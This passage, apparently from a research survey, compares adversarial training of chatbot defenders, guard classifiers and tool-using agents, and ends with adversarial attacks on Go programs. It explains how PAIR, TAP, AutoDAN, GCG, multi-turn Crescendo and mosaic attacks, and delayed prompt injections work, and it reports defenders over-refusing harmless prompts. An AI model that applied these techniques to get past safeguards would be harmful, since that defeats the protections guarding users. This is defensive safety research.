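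The full game is the worst of the four kinds of training when judged only by attack success. The defender trained with the full game gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the attacks, compared with 12.7% for the defender trained without a game. But the defender trained without a game refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

The defender answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But those prompts are mostly short, direct questions that sound dangerous, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are more elaborate. The defender may have learned to tend to refuse elaborate prompts in general, which would stop many attacks but also block many legitimate requests.

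Which defender is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $h$ be the share of disguised prompts that are harmful, $a$ the attack success rate and $f$ the share of harmless disguised prompts that the defender refuses. If a harmful answer costs 1 and a needless refusal costs $k$, the average cost per disguised prompt is

$$C = h\,a + (1-h)\,k\,f$$

The full game has the lower cost when

$$0.198\,h + 0.032\,(1-h)\,k \;<\; 0.127\,h + 0.504\,(1-h)\,k, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\,\frac{1-h}{h} > 0.15$$

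The defender trained with the full game refuses far fewer harmless requests but lets more attacks through. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it is better unless a harmful answer is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. With ten harmless prompts for every harmful one, that threshold rises to about 66 times. The full game therefore gives the better defender for most chatbots.

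The frozen attacker already provided most of this benefit. When half the prompts are harmful and both kinds of mistake count equally, its defender makes 21 mistakes per 200 prompts, slightly fewer than the 23 made by the defender from the full game. The reason to let the attacker learn is that the defender stays more useful in ordinary use. The defender trained against the frozen attacker refused 19% of XSTest's harmless prompts and lost ten points on AlpacaEval 2, while the full game left both scores almost unchanged.

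*MAGIC* describes its variant with no game as training on plain harmful prompts, while the full game uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. If the variant had no harmless seeds, nothing in its rewards discouraged refusal, and adding them might have fixed much of the over-refusal without an attacker.

The two baselines without an attacker also behaved differently, although both started from Qwen2.5-7B and used plain requests from WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues' baseline, without supervised training, had an attack success rate of 59.4% and answered 98.5% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. The figures for the *MAGIC* baseline were 12.7% and 49.6%. The learning algorithms, judges and response formats differed, and perhaps the seeds did too. Liu and colleagues' baseline was too permissive and the *MAGIC* baseline was too strict, which explains why adding an attacker seemed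 to reduce successful attacks in the first case and refusals in the second.

### Fixed, frozen and evolving attackers in DARWIN

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing baseline, a defender trained on a fixed set of disguised attacks. The defender is a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe so that a system can block the unsafe ones before they reach the chatbot. It starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

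DARWIN's attacker is unusual because its weights never change. An ordinary language model writes the attacks, following strategies from a pool that grows from 50 to 200. The system finds new strategies in public sources, combines and alters old ones, and revises those that fail. It discards any candidate that is too similar to an existing strategy or that succeeds less than 80% of the time against a test model. DARWIN is therefore neither self-play nor co-training in the strict sense, but it can still be used to test whether an adaptive opponent is better than a fixed one.

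If one strategy fails, the attacker picks another to apply on top of it. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability of trying strategy $j$ after strategy $i$. After each attempt, the system updates

$$T_{ij} \leftarrow T_{ij} + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_k T_{jk} - T_{ij}\Big]$$

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The reward $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With 200 strategies, each probability starts at 0.5%. A single success raises it to about 9.5%, while a failure barely changes it. The attacker thus quickly learns which combinations work on the current target.

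The guard trains for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguises harmful requests from WildJailbreak and harmless ones from OR-Bench. The attacker makes up to 20 attempts per request, stopping when the guard mislabels one. A separate model removes disguises that change the request's meaning. The guard then trains on 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, and on the plain versions of all 250. Disguising the harmless requests too keeps the guard from treating every elaborate prompt as an attack.

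Qi and colleagues compared the full system with four variants that had the same budget and number of samples. The fixed dataset came from the final attacker, which had all 200 strategies, so it is a strong baseline. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that each guard caught on nine benchmarks, none of which supplied the training requests.

| Training | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
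| None | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Fixed dataset of disguised prompts | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| New prompts from a fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| New prompts from a fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Growing pool that ignores feedback from the current guard | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Full system | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Training on the fixed dataset produced nearly half of the 10.3-point improvement. Writing new prompts with the same 200 strategies added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker evolve added another 2.5. The full system missed about half as many harmful prompts as training on the fixed dataset did. This is the cleanest evidence of the three that an adaptive opponent helps.

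In this system, the gain from evolution seems to require feedback from the current guard. When the pool grew without that feedback, the result was slightly worse than with a fixed attacker that had all 200 strategies from the start.

Qi and colleagues report that the full system passed 97.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 80.0% of JailBreakBench's, but they don't report pass rates on harmless prompts for these four variants. In another experiment, when they stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, the guard caught more harmful prompts, but its pass rate on JailBreakBench's harmless prompts dropped from 80% to 59%. Without any harmless training prompts, it was 25%. A difference of 2.5 points in harmful prompts caught could therefore partly reflect a stricter guard.

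The gains also vary widely across benchmarks. On HarmBench, the guard already caught 98.2% of harmful prompts before training. On S-Eval, its detection rate rose from 52% to 90%, and that rise accounts for about 40% of the overall improvement. Qi and colleagues give only averages for the variants, so a single benchmark could account for most of the gap between them. They also list only one random seed for training, and small gaps might change with another.

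### Attack families outside DARWIN's training

Qi and colleagues also reserved some families of attack for testing, keeping them out of both the attacker's development and the guard's training. They defined a family by how the attack works, not by its wording. They applied 30 strategies from the reserved families to 100 new harmful requests, and used filters and manual checks to remove anything that resembled the training material. They tested every guard on the same prompts.

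The share of these attacks that got past the guard fell from 54% when the pool had 50 strategies to 26% when it had 200. The final share was 38% with a pool that grew without feedback and 49% with a fixed pool.

The large difference between 49% and 26% in the last comparison combines the effects of adapting to the guard and having four times as many strategies, since the fixed pool had only 50. Qi and colleagues had an attacker with a fixed pool of 200, which would have separated the two effects, but did not include it in this test. The comparison between 38% and 26% is more informative because both pools grew. It suggests that feedback from the guard helps against new methods as well as familiar ones.

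A fixed test also doesn't let the attacker respond to the defender. DARWIN's attacker, allowed up to 60 attempts per request, succeeded on every request against *MAGIC*'s 7-billion-parameter defender and took fewer than three attempts on average.

### Three scores for the same defender

Comparing results from different papers is much less reliable than comparing variants within one. Liu and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues report conflicting WildJailbreak scores for Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B, and *MAGIC* reports a third set.

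| Measured by | Untrained | After Self-RedTeam | Reduction | Method of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 points | WildGuard as judge, average of three runs |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 17.1 points | Prompts and settings of the Ai2 safety toolkit |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1% | 44.2% | 25.9 points | Qwen3Guard as judge, released model |

The checkpoint could explain some of the variation, because Liu and colleagues report an average over three training runs, whereas *MAGIC* tested the one model they released. Supervised training does not seem to be the reason, because *MAGIC* measured an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 34.3% for the released model, close to the 34.9% that Liu and colleagues report with supervised training and far from the 20.7% they report without it.

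Most of the difference between Liu and colleagues' results and those in *MAGIC* probably comes from the use of different judges. The two papers' scores for the untrained Qwen model differ by 16 points, although *MAGIC* followed the same procedure for generating responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, *MAGIC* used WildGuard instead of Qwen3Guard, and the scores for the untrained model nearly agree, at 65.9% and 67.5%. No simple correction would make the two judges comparable, because Qwen3Guard gave the untrained Qwen model a lower attack success rate than WildGuard on WildJailbreak but a higher one on WildGuardTest.

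La Malfa and colleagues' high figure may be due to their prompts. Liu and colleagues kept the hidden-reasoning format in their tests, whereas La Malfa and colleagues used the toolkit's own prompts. If these left out the instruction to reason first, the trained defender was tested in an unfamiliar format, but the untrained model would not have been at a disadvantage. That would fit the WildJailbreak scores, where the large gap appears only after training.

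The format explanation does not fit the other benchmarks, however. On WildGuardTest, the two groups' scores agree even after training. On DAN, La Malfa and colleagues' scores are about 20 points higher both before and after training. The format may partly explain the discrepancy, but something else must differ too.

All three groups found that Self-RedTeam improved on the untrained model, so that conclusion does not depend on the evaluation method. Its advantage over training on fixed prompts is less certain. For this model, the advantage was 7.7 points with supervised training, much smaller than the differences between the groups' measurements. Only Liu and colleagues tested the defender trained on fixed prompts. Running both defenders with a different judge and the same response format would test whether the advantage remains.

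## Performance on attacks and inputs not seen in training

Defenders trained against a learning attacker also resist several attack methods not used in training. This training improves their resistance much less when the attack is spread over a whole conversation. The evidence on natural distribution shifts comes mainly from image classifiers trained without self-play.

### New attack methods

The test that differs least from training uses a single harmful message from a different kind of attacker. *MAGIC* tests five automated attack methods on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

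| Method | How it attacks | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the plain request | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PAIR | A language model rewords the request, reads the response and tries again | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but tries several rewordings at once and pursues the best | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm recombines and alters readable prompts | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
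| AutoDAN-turbo | A language model builds up a library of strategies and reuses those that work | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| GCG | A search guided by the model's gradients adds a string of odd characters | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |

Depending on the attack method, *MAGIC*'s training cut attack success by 27% to 74%, and Self-RedTeam's by 11% to 49%. Liu and colleagues ran their own tests of Self-RedTeam against PAIR and AutoDAN, using a different judge. On their 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. On the smallest model, AutoDAN's success rate fell proportionally less, from 51.8% to 45.2%.

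Both papers tested the 7B model against PAIR and AutoDAN, and their results roughly agree, which is reassuring because their WildJailbreak scores conflict. Liu and colleagues measured a relative reduction of about 39% for each method, while *MAGIC* reports figures equivalent to 28% for PAIR and 37% for AutoDAN.

Some of the five methods resemble the training attacks more than others. In PAIR and TAP, a language model disguises the request, as the attacker did in training. *MAGIC*'s tests used Qwen2.5-7B for this without further training, and *MAGIC*'s 7B attacker started from the same model. The main difference is that PAIR and TAP revise their prompts based on the defender's responses.

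GCG is much further from training, because an attacker that writes ordinary text would hardly ever produce its strings. *MAGIC*'s relative gain is largest here, but some of it comes from refusing the plain request more often. The trained 7B defender failed on 13.4% of plain requests and 11.3% of requests with GCG's strings added, so the strings didn't help the attacker. They did help on the 14B model, where *MAGIC*'s defender failed on 6.3% of plain requests and 22.8% of those with GCG, compared with 17.8% and 44.7% for the original model.

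Much of a model's vulnerability to AutoDAN-turbo can remain after training. *MAGIC*'s trained defender failed less often than the original 7B model on plain requests, but the attack still raised its failure rate by 41 points, compared with 49 for the original.

The attacks also had small budgets. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN each ran for three iterations, and GCG ran for 50 steps. PAIR alone often needs up to twenty queries to succeed, and a determined attacker would make more attempts than these tests allowed. DARWIN's attacker, with up to 60 attempts per request, beat the same *MAGIC* defender on every request.

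### Cheaper defences on the same tests

*MAGIC* also includes two defences that need no training. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt with random changes to a few characters, collects a response to each and takes a majority vote on whether the prompt was a jailbreak. Self-Eval has the model check its own response and blocks the response if the model labels it "harmful".

On Qwen2.5-7B, *MAGIC* beat both against all five attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, its margin over Self-Eval was often small. PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time against the original Llama, 21.6% with Self-Eval and 20.9% after *MAGIC*'s training. For AutoDAN-turbo, the rates were 59.7%, 35.3% and 26.6%. A developer who needs some protection quickly could therefore get much of it from a second call to the same model, although that call adds computation to every response.

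One result suggests caution about small differences in these tests. Self-Eval raised AutoDAN-turbo's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 75.0% to 89.1%, although a filter that only blocks responses shouldn't make a model easier to attack. The blocked responses may have led the search to better strategies, or results for this attack may vary a lot from run to run.

More seriously, neither paper ran these attacks against a defender trained on fixed adversarial data. The results show that robustness extends to new attack methods, but not that self-play extends it further than ordinary safety training would. The best evidence on that question is still DARWIN's test with held-out attack families, in which feedback from the current guard helped.

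### Attacks planned over several turns

Self-RedTeam trains its defender on exchanges of one prompt and one response, so multi-turn conversations are a new format for it. In X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, one language model draws up several plans for leading a conversation towards a harmful request, and another carries them out, adapting its messages to the replies.

Liu and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation. Attack success fell from 88% to 62% for the 3B model, from 88% to 80% for the 7B model and from 76% to 66% for the 14B model. The 3B model's drop amounts to 13 requests and is probably real. The 7B and 14B models' drops amount to four and five requests, and could be due to chance. Even if every changed outcome had favoured the defender, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

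*MAGIC* uses a larger test, with 158 requests, ten plans for each and a 72-billion-parameter attacker. It reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.7% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 50.4% | 89.9% |
| *MAGIC* | 43.0% | 85.4% |

Per attempt, Self-RedTeam's training made practically no difference, and *MAGIC*'s made a modest one. *MAGIC*'s defender may have had an advantage, because it may have already seen the multi-turn format in training. *MAGIC* describes extending the game to several turns by changing the attacker's instructions, but does not say clearly whether the tested defender trained on such conversations.

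### Why ten attempts succeed so much more often than one

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. With *MAGIC*'s 43.0% per attempt, the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts puts the chance of at least one success in ten at

$$1-(1-0.43)^{10} \approx 99.6\%$$

The same calculation gives 99.9% for the untrained model. So if attempts were independent, a 15% relative cut in the success rate per attempt would barely lower an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

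The measured rates are lower than this because the attempts are not independent. Some requests resist all ten plans while others give way to most of them. Every successful attempt belongs to a request that fell at least once, so the rate per attempt splits exactly into two factors:

$$\text{success per attempt} = \text{share of requests that fell} \times \text{success rate on those requests}$$

For the untrained model this is $0.949 \times 0.534$, for Self-RedTeam $0.899 \times 0.561$ and for *MAGIC* $0.854 \times 0.504$. For all three models, about half of the attempts succeeded on requests where at least one did. *MAGIC*'s gain came mostly from an increase in the number of requests on which all ten plans failed. Self-RedTeam's defender also blocked all ten plans on a few more requests than the untrained model, but it failed slightly more often on the rest.

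The attack success rate per attempt is relevant to attackers who try only once, while the rate over ten attempts is more relevant to those who keep trying or automate their attempts. To stop persistent attackers, developers need a very low success rate per attempt or a way to detect repeated attempts.

### Requests split into harmless pieces

X-Teaming's conversations usually drift towards something a reader would recognize as harmful. *Reflections and Fragments* is about mosaic attacks, in which no single message has to look harmful. To get the program that deletes government files, for example, an attacker might ask in one message how a script lists the contents of a folder, in another how to run a script on a schedule, and in a third how to delete files without a confirmation prompt. Programmers ask each of these questions every day.

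The paper defines this precisely. Let $x_t$ be the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ the defender's response, in a conversation $\tau$ of $N$ turns with a malicious goal $\omega$. The conversation is a mosaic if

$$\text{LocalBad}_\omega(x_t,y_t)=0 \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \text{Fail}_\omega(\tau)=1$$

The first condition means that no exchange is harmful by itself, and the second that the whole conversation is.

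A defender that reads only the latest message can't be both safe and useful here. If the last of the three questions comes from a saboteur in one conversation and a system administrator in another, the defender sees the same text and must answer with the same probability $a$ in both. That probability is both the saboteur's chance of success and the administrator's chance of getting help. Ruling out failure requires $a = 0$, so the administrator would never get help.

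A defender that reads only the last few messages can miss an attack split across a conversation, because the attacker can put enough small talk between the pieces to push the earlier ones out of view. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that no fixed window of recent messages is enough in general. Under certain assumptions, it is enough to keep a running record of everything relevant to safety, which the paper calls a watchman. The defender refuses if, based on the record, its answer could complete something harmful, and answers otherwise.

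An exact record of which of $m$ relevant pieces have appeared can need $2^m$ different states, one for each combination, but storing the current state takes only $m$ bits. Judging which combinations are dangerous is harder. If a monitor wrongly passes a dangerous message with probability at most $\delta_{\text{FN}}$, the chance of failure over a conversation of $N$ turns is at most $N\delta_{\text{FN}}$. An error rate of 2% per message thus allows up to a 6% chance of failure over three turns and 40% over twenty.

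The impossibility result applies to filters that inspect messages one at a time. Chatbots normally read the whole conversation, so they already have the information they need. But a defender trained only on single messages has never been rewarded for connecting one message to an earlier one.

### Training on split requests

*Reflections and Fragments* trains attackers and defenders on three-turn conversations, starting from 815 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. A judge decides who won and also scores, after each turn, how far the conversation has moved towards the harmful goal. If the scores are 10, 40 and 90 out of 100, the attacker earns 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 for the three turns, and the defender loses the same amounts. Unlike a single verdict at the end, these rewards let both players learn which turn contributed most to the harmful goal.

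The judge also has a separate label, "defanged", for attacks too diluted to pose a threat. Without this label, the defender would get full credit for resisting them.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after the defender's training. An untrained copy of the same model wrote the attacks in every case.

| Model | Held-out requests from the training sources | Requests from WildJailbreak | Crescendo, a different multi-turn attack | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused |
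|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0 → 7.7 | 15.4 → 7.3 | 28 → 27 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 63.0 → 48.5 | 42.1 → 36.2 | 73 → 61 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 → 4.6 | 6.0 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 5.8 | not reported |

The paper also reports large reductions in attack success on the benchmark AdvBench. Its main text treats AdvBench as out of distribution, but according to an appendix, 475 of the 520 requests were in the training pool, so those results are weak evidence about unseen requests. WildJailbreak is the better test, and on it the Qwen defender cut attack success by about half, while the Gemma defender cut it by only 14%. Many WildJailbreak requests can't be split into harmless pieces, which lowers success rates for any attacker.

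The Qwen defender also resisted the attacker it had trained with better than the original model did. On AdvBench and WildJailbreak combined, that attacker succeeded in 23.5% of conversations with the original model and 10.9% with the trained one. However, half of those requests come from AdvBench, and the defender had already faced this attacker in training.

These defenders may not really be piecing the fragments together. After training, the Qwen defender refused 42% of WildJailbreak attacks at the first turn, when there was nothing yet to connect, up from 27% before. In 4.4% of conversations it explicitly mentioned that a request had been broken up, slightly less often than before training. It may mostly have become more suspicious of certain subjects and openings. That would fit the rise in refused harmless requests, and also the rise in attack success against it from 6% to 18% on AdvBench's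 requests about drugs.

Crescendo is the clearest test of transfer between formats. The attack starts with an innocent question and escalates, building each message on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the attacker backs up and rephrases. In tests on 260 harmful requests, only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. The Qwen defender, which had halved the success of mosaic attacks, did no better than the original model.

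Training on one kind of multi-turn attack therefore does not reliably protect against another. Gemma also had the largest recorded rise in refusals of harmless requests, so its better result against Crescendo could partly be due to refusing more requests in general. The paper does not report refusal rates for harmless conversations in the Crescendo test, which would help to check this explanation.

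### Injections that take effect later

An attacker can change how a prompt injection delivers an instruction to an agent without changing the instruction's goal. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *CODEL*. They rewrote by hand 48 injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. The original injections tell the agent to misuse a tool immediately. The rewritten ones work the same goal into a plausible workflow, so the agent makes several normal tool calls before it does any harm.

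Existing defences failed much more often on the rewritten attacks, which kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the injection the same as in the originals. Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, went from 3 failures to 10. PIGuard, a detector that scans incoming text, went from 7 to 16. TSGuard, which checks each proposed tool call, went from 4 to 26.

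Their own system, CoDeL, trains an agent against attacks of this delayed kind. Its attacker is neither a copy of the defender nor a model that learns. It is a search program that uses another language model, GLM-5.2, to write injections. For each task, the program builds a tree of choices: when to inject, which method to use and what text to insert. It prefers branches with a high value of

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

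$N_v$ counts the attempts through branch $v$, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts the successes among them, and $N_u$ counts the attempts through the parent branch. $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is the average delay between when the agent reads the injection and when it first departs from the task, as a fraction of the run. In a run of ten steps, an injection that the agent reads at step 2 and acts on at step 5 has a delay of 0.3. The second term, with weight $C$, favours rarely tried branches, as in Safety Self-Play's replay formula.

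Each round of search finds injections that still fool the current agent, and the agent then trains on them. The agent earns 3.2 points for a step in which it refuses the injection and advances the user's task. It loses half a point overall if it refuses the injection but wastes the step, and 8 points on the safety term if it obeys the injection. As in GPT-Red's agent tasks, the agent can't earn a good reward by abandoning the user's task.

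On AgentDojo, CoDeL cut the success rate of attacks against a Qwen2.5-7B agent from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 43.2% to 83.1%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the search with a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate fell only to 9.7%. As in the jailbreak comparisons, fixed data produced most of the improvement, and an adaptive opponent added to it.

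### Injections that adapt to the defence

The harder tests use AutoDojo and ASPI, two attack suites that build on AgentDojo's tasks and adapt their injections to the defence being tested. CoDeL's agent did not train on either. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| TSGuard | higher than 18.9% | 19.5% |
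| PIGuard | about 42% | 29.9% |

CoDeL did best on both suites, but adaptive attacks weakened it too. Its failure rate was nearly twice as high on AutoDojo as under ordinary AgentDojo attacks, and three times as high on ASPI. Meta-SecAlign's failure rate, which was higher than CoDeL's throughout, rose by a factor of about 2.8 on AutoDojo and 2.6 on ASPI. Yang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks erode the other defences while theirs "holds", which seems too strong to me given these increases.

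Yang and colleagues give no rates for an agent without a defence, so the size of the reduction on these suites is unknown. They also did not test the version of CoDeL that trained on fixed attacks. That version has the same rewards and starting point as the full system, so testing it would have shown whether the adaptive search itself helps against attackers that adapt.

A third test, LatentDojo, consists of 132 attacks that CoDeL's own search found against a frozen defender. CoDeL again did best, but the test favours it, much as OpenAI's own attacks favour GPT-5.6. Continued search against the frozen defender raised attack success from 27% to 66%.

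### Ordinary inputs from new sources

Liu and colleagues, *MAGIC* and *Reflections and Fragments* do not test whether self-play helps with natural shifts, such as the records clerk's office jargon. The closest they come is checking that training did not worsen performance on ordinary tasks.

In *MAGIC*, training did little damage to performance on most tests. The 7B model followed checkable instructions 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% before training, and its score on a broad test of academic knowledge hardly changed. The 14B model's win rate in ordinary conversation fell more, from 38.1% to 31.0%. These results suggest that adversarial training usually has little effect on how a model handles ordinary inputs, but they don't show that it helps with unfamiliar ones.

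Researchers have studied the question more directly in image classifiers. The adversarial training there uses gradient-based attacks within a small limit $\epsilon$, as in the formula at the start, and involves no self-play, so the results are only an analogy for language models.

Much of this work uses a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. It applies common corruptions, such as noise, to ordinary test images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) shows how researchers now test adversarially trained models. It averages accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For natural shifts, it also uses CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten kinds of object as the popular CIFAR-10 collection, and images of those objects from another source. Its measure of degradation is

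$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy on ordinary images} - \text{accuracy on shifted images}}{\text{accuracy on ordinary images}}$$

This measure can be misleading because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose an ordinary classifier falls from 95% to 76% under corruption, and an adversarially trained one falls from 85% to 75%. The second has the better $\Delta$, 12% compared with 20%, but a user would prefer the first because it gets more of the corrupted images right.

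This kind of training is unlikely to give full protection. The attacker can typically change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Fog or evening light can change most values by 50 levels and leave the picture easy to recognize. Such an image is far outside the range covered in training, so any benefit has to come from generalization.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares four adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Average accuracy ranged from 70.9% to 75.7%, but the models still misclassified about half the images in the worst of the ten classes, where accuracy ranged from 49.3% to 54.7%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained classifier, so it can't be used to tell whether adversarial training helped.

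Another approach changes what the inner search looks for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing the small pixel changes with a model of natural variation, which describes how images change with some nuisance such as lighting. If $G(x,\delta)$ is the image $x$ under setting $\delta$ of that nuisance, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

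The search now finds the worst realistic lighting for each image. When nobody can write $G$ by hand, a network can learn it from data before the classifier's training starts. The same idea might work for language models. An attacker would rewrite harmless requests in the styles of different professions and earn reward when the defender misunderstands or refuses them. As with any attacker, the defender would train only on variation that $G$ can produce.

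### Results by kind of shift

The table lists the main results in order of how far the attacks or inputs are from those seen in training. Unless noted otherwise, reductions are relative to the same model before training.

| Shift and test | Relative reduction in failures | Failures that remain | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods: PAIR and AutoDAN on Self-RedTeam, three sizes | 13–51% | 11–45% | Fairly good; two groups roughly agree at 7B, but there is no fixed-data baseline |
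| New methods: five attacks on *MAGIC*, 7B | 27–74% | 11–55% | Fair; small attack budgets and no fixed-data baseline |
| New format: X-Teaming, at least one success in ten attempts | 9–30% for Self-RedTeam, 10% for *MAGIC* | 62–80% and 85% | Weak for Self-RedTeam, with 50 requests; better for *MAGIC*, with 158 |
| New requests, split over three turns as in training | 14–53% | 4–36% | Fair; three models, but more refusals of harmless requests |
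| New format: Crescendo, after training on split requests | 4–16% | 6–61% | Fairly good; significant for one model of three |
| New format: adaptive injections on CoDeL | 29–57% below the best other defence | 8–12% | Fair; no rate for an undefended agent |
| Natural shift: image classifiers with added noise | Unknown | 24–29% | Weak; no ordinary classifier for comparison, and no self-play |

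## Go programs and newly trained adversaries

The experiments with Go programs used newly trained adversaries, unlike most of the tests on language models. The method used for Go comes from earlier work on simulated robots.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robotics

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robot controllers that another group had trained by self-play. In one game, a simulated humanoid runs for a finish line while another tries to block it. The runner had practised against randomly chosen earlier versions of the blocker, which should have prepared it for a range of opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, so that a new blocker could treat it as part of a fixed environment. They trained the new blocker for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training had taken. It lay contorted on the ground, never standing up, and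 won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

The adversary won because the runner could see its position. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

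Training the runner against this adversary protected it, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically blocking the runner. Gleave and colleagues thought that many rounds of such training might protect against a range of adversaries, an idea that the Go experiments later tested.

### Why Go is a favourable test

The robots were less capable than people, so better agents might be more robust. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is far stronger than human professionals in normal games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give further reasons to expect robustness to be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves each turn. Go is also zero-sum, so a program need not give up ordinary strength to become robust, whereas a chatbot that becomes more cautious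 may refuse more harmless requests. Finally, the rules determine the winner, so no judge can get the result wrong.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo's network from December 2023 is superhuman with about 64 visits. More visits give the program more chances to detect a bad move before playing it.

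### An adversary that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries from random weights against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

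Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different adversary that also beat the original KataGo, winning 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, although it loses to amateurs. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

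The result also shows that KataGo was far from a Nash equilibrium despite its superhuman strength. If the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play wins at least half the games on average against any opponent. The adversary won 97%, so KataGo's opponent could gain at least 47 percentage points over the equilibrium value.

### The cyclic weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

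The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually takes away its liberties. An amateur would easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

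David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network may have learned to count liberties by passing information from stone to stone. Such a method can work on a group that branches but fail on one that loops back to itself, for instance by counting the same liberties twice. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu wrote that the method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. According to the essay, this is probably not the whole explanation, because KataGo solves some simpler problems with liberties inside a group.

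People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This reduced the old adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the defended program, which raised the adversary's win rate to 92%. The fine-tuning took 8% of the computation used for the defence, and the new attack was only a slight variation on the old one.

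With more search, KataGo did better but still lost many games. The table gives the win rate of an adversary trained against each network.

| KataGo network | Training on cyclic positions | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
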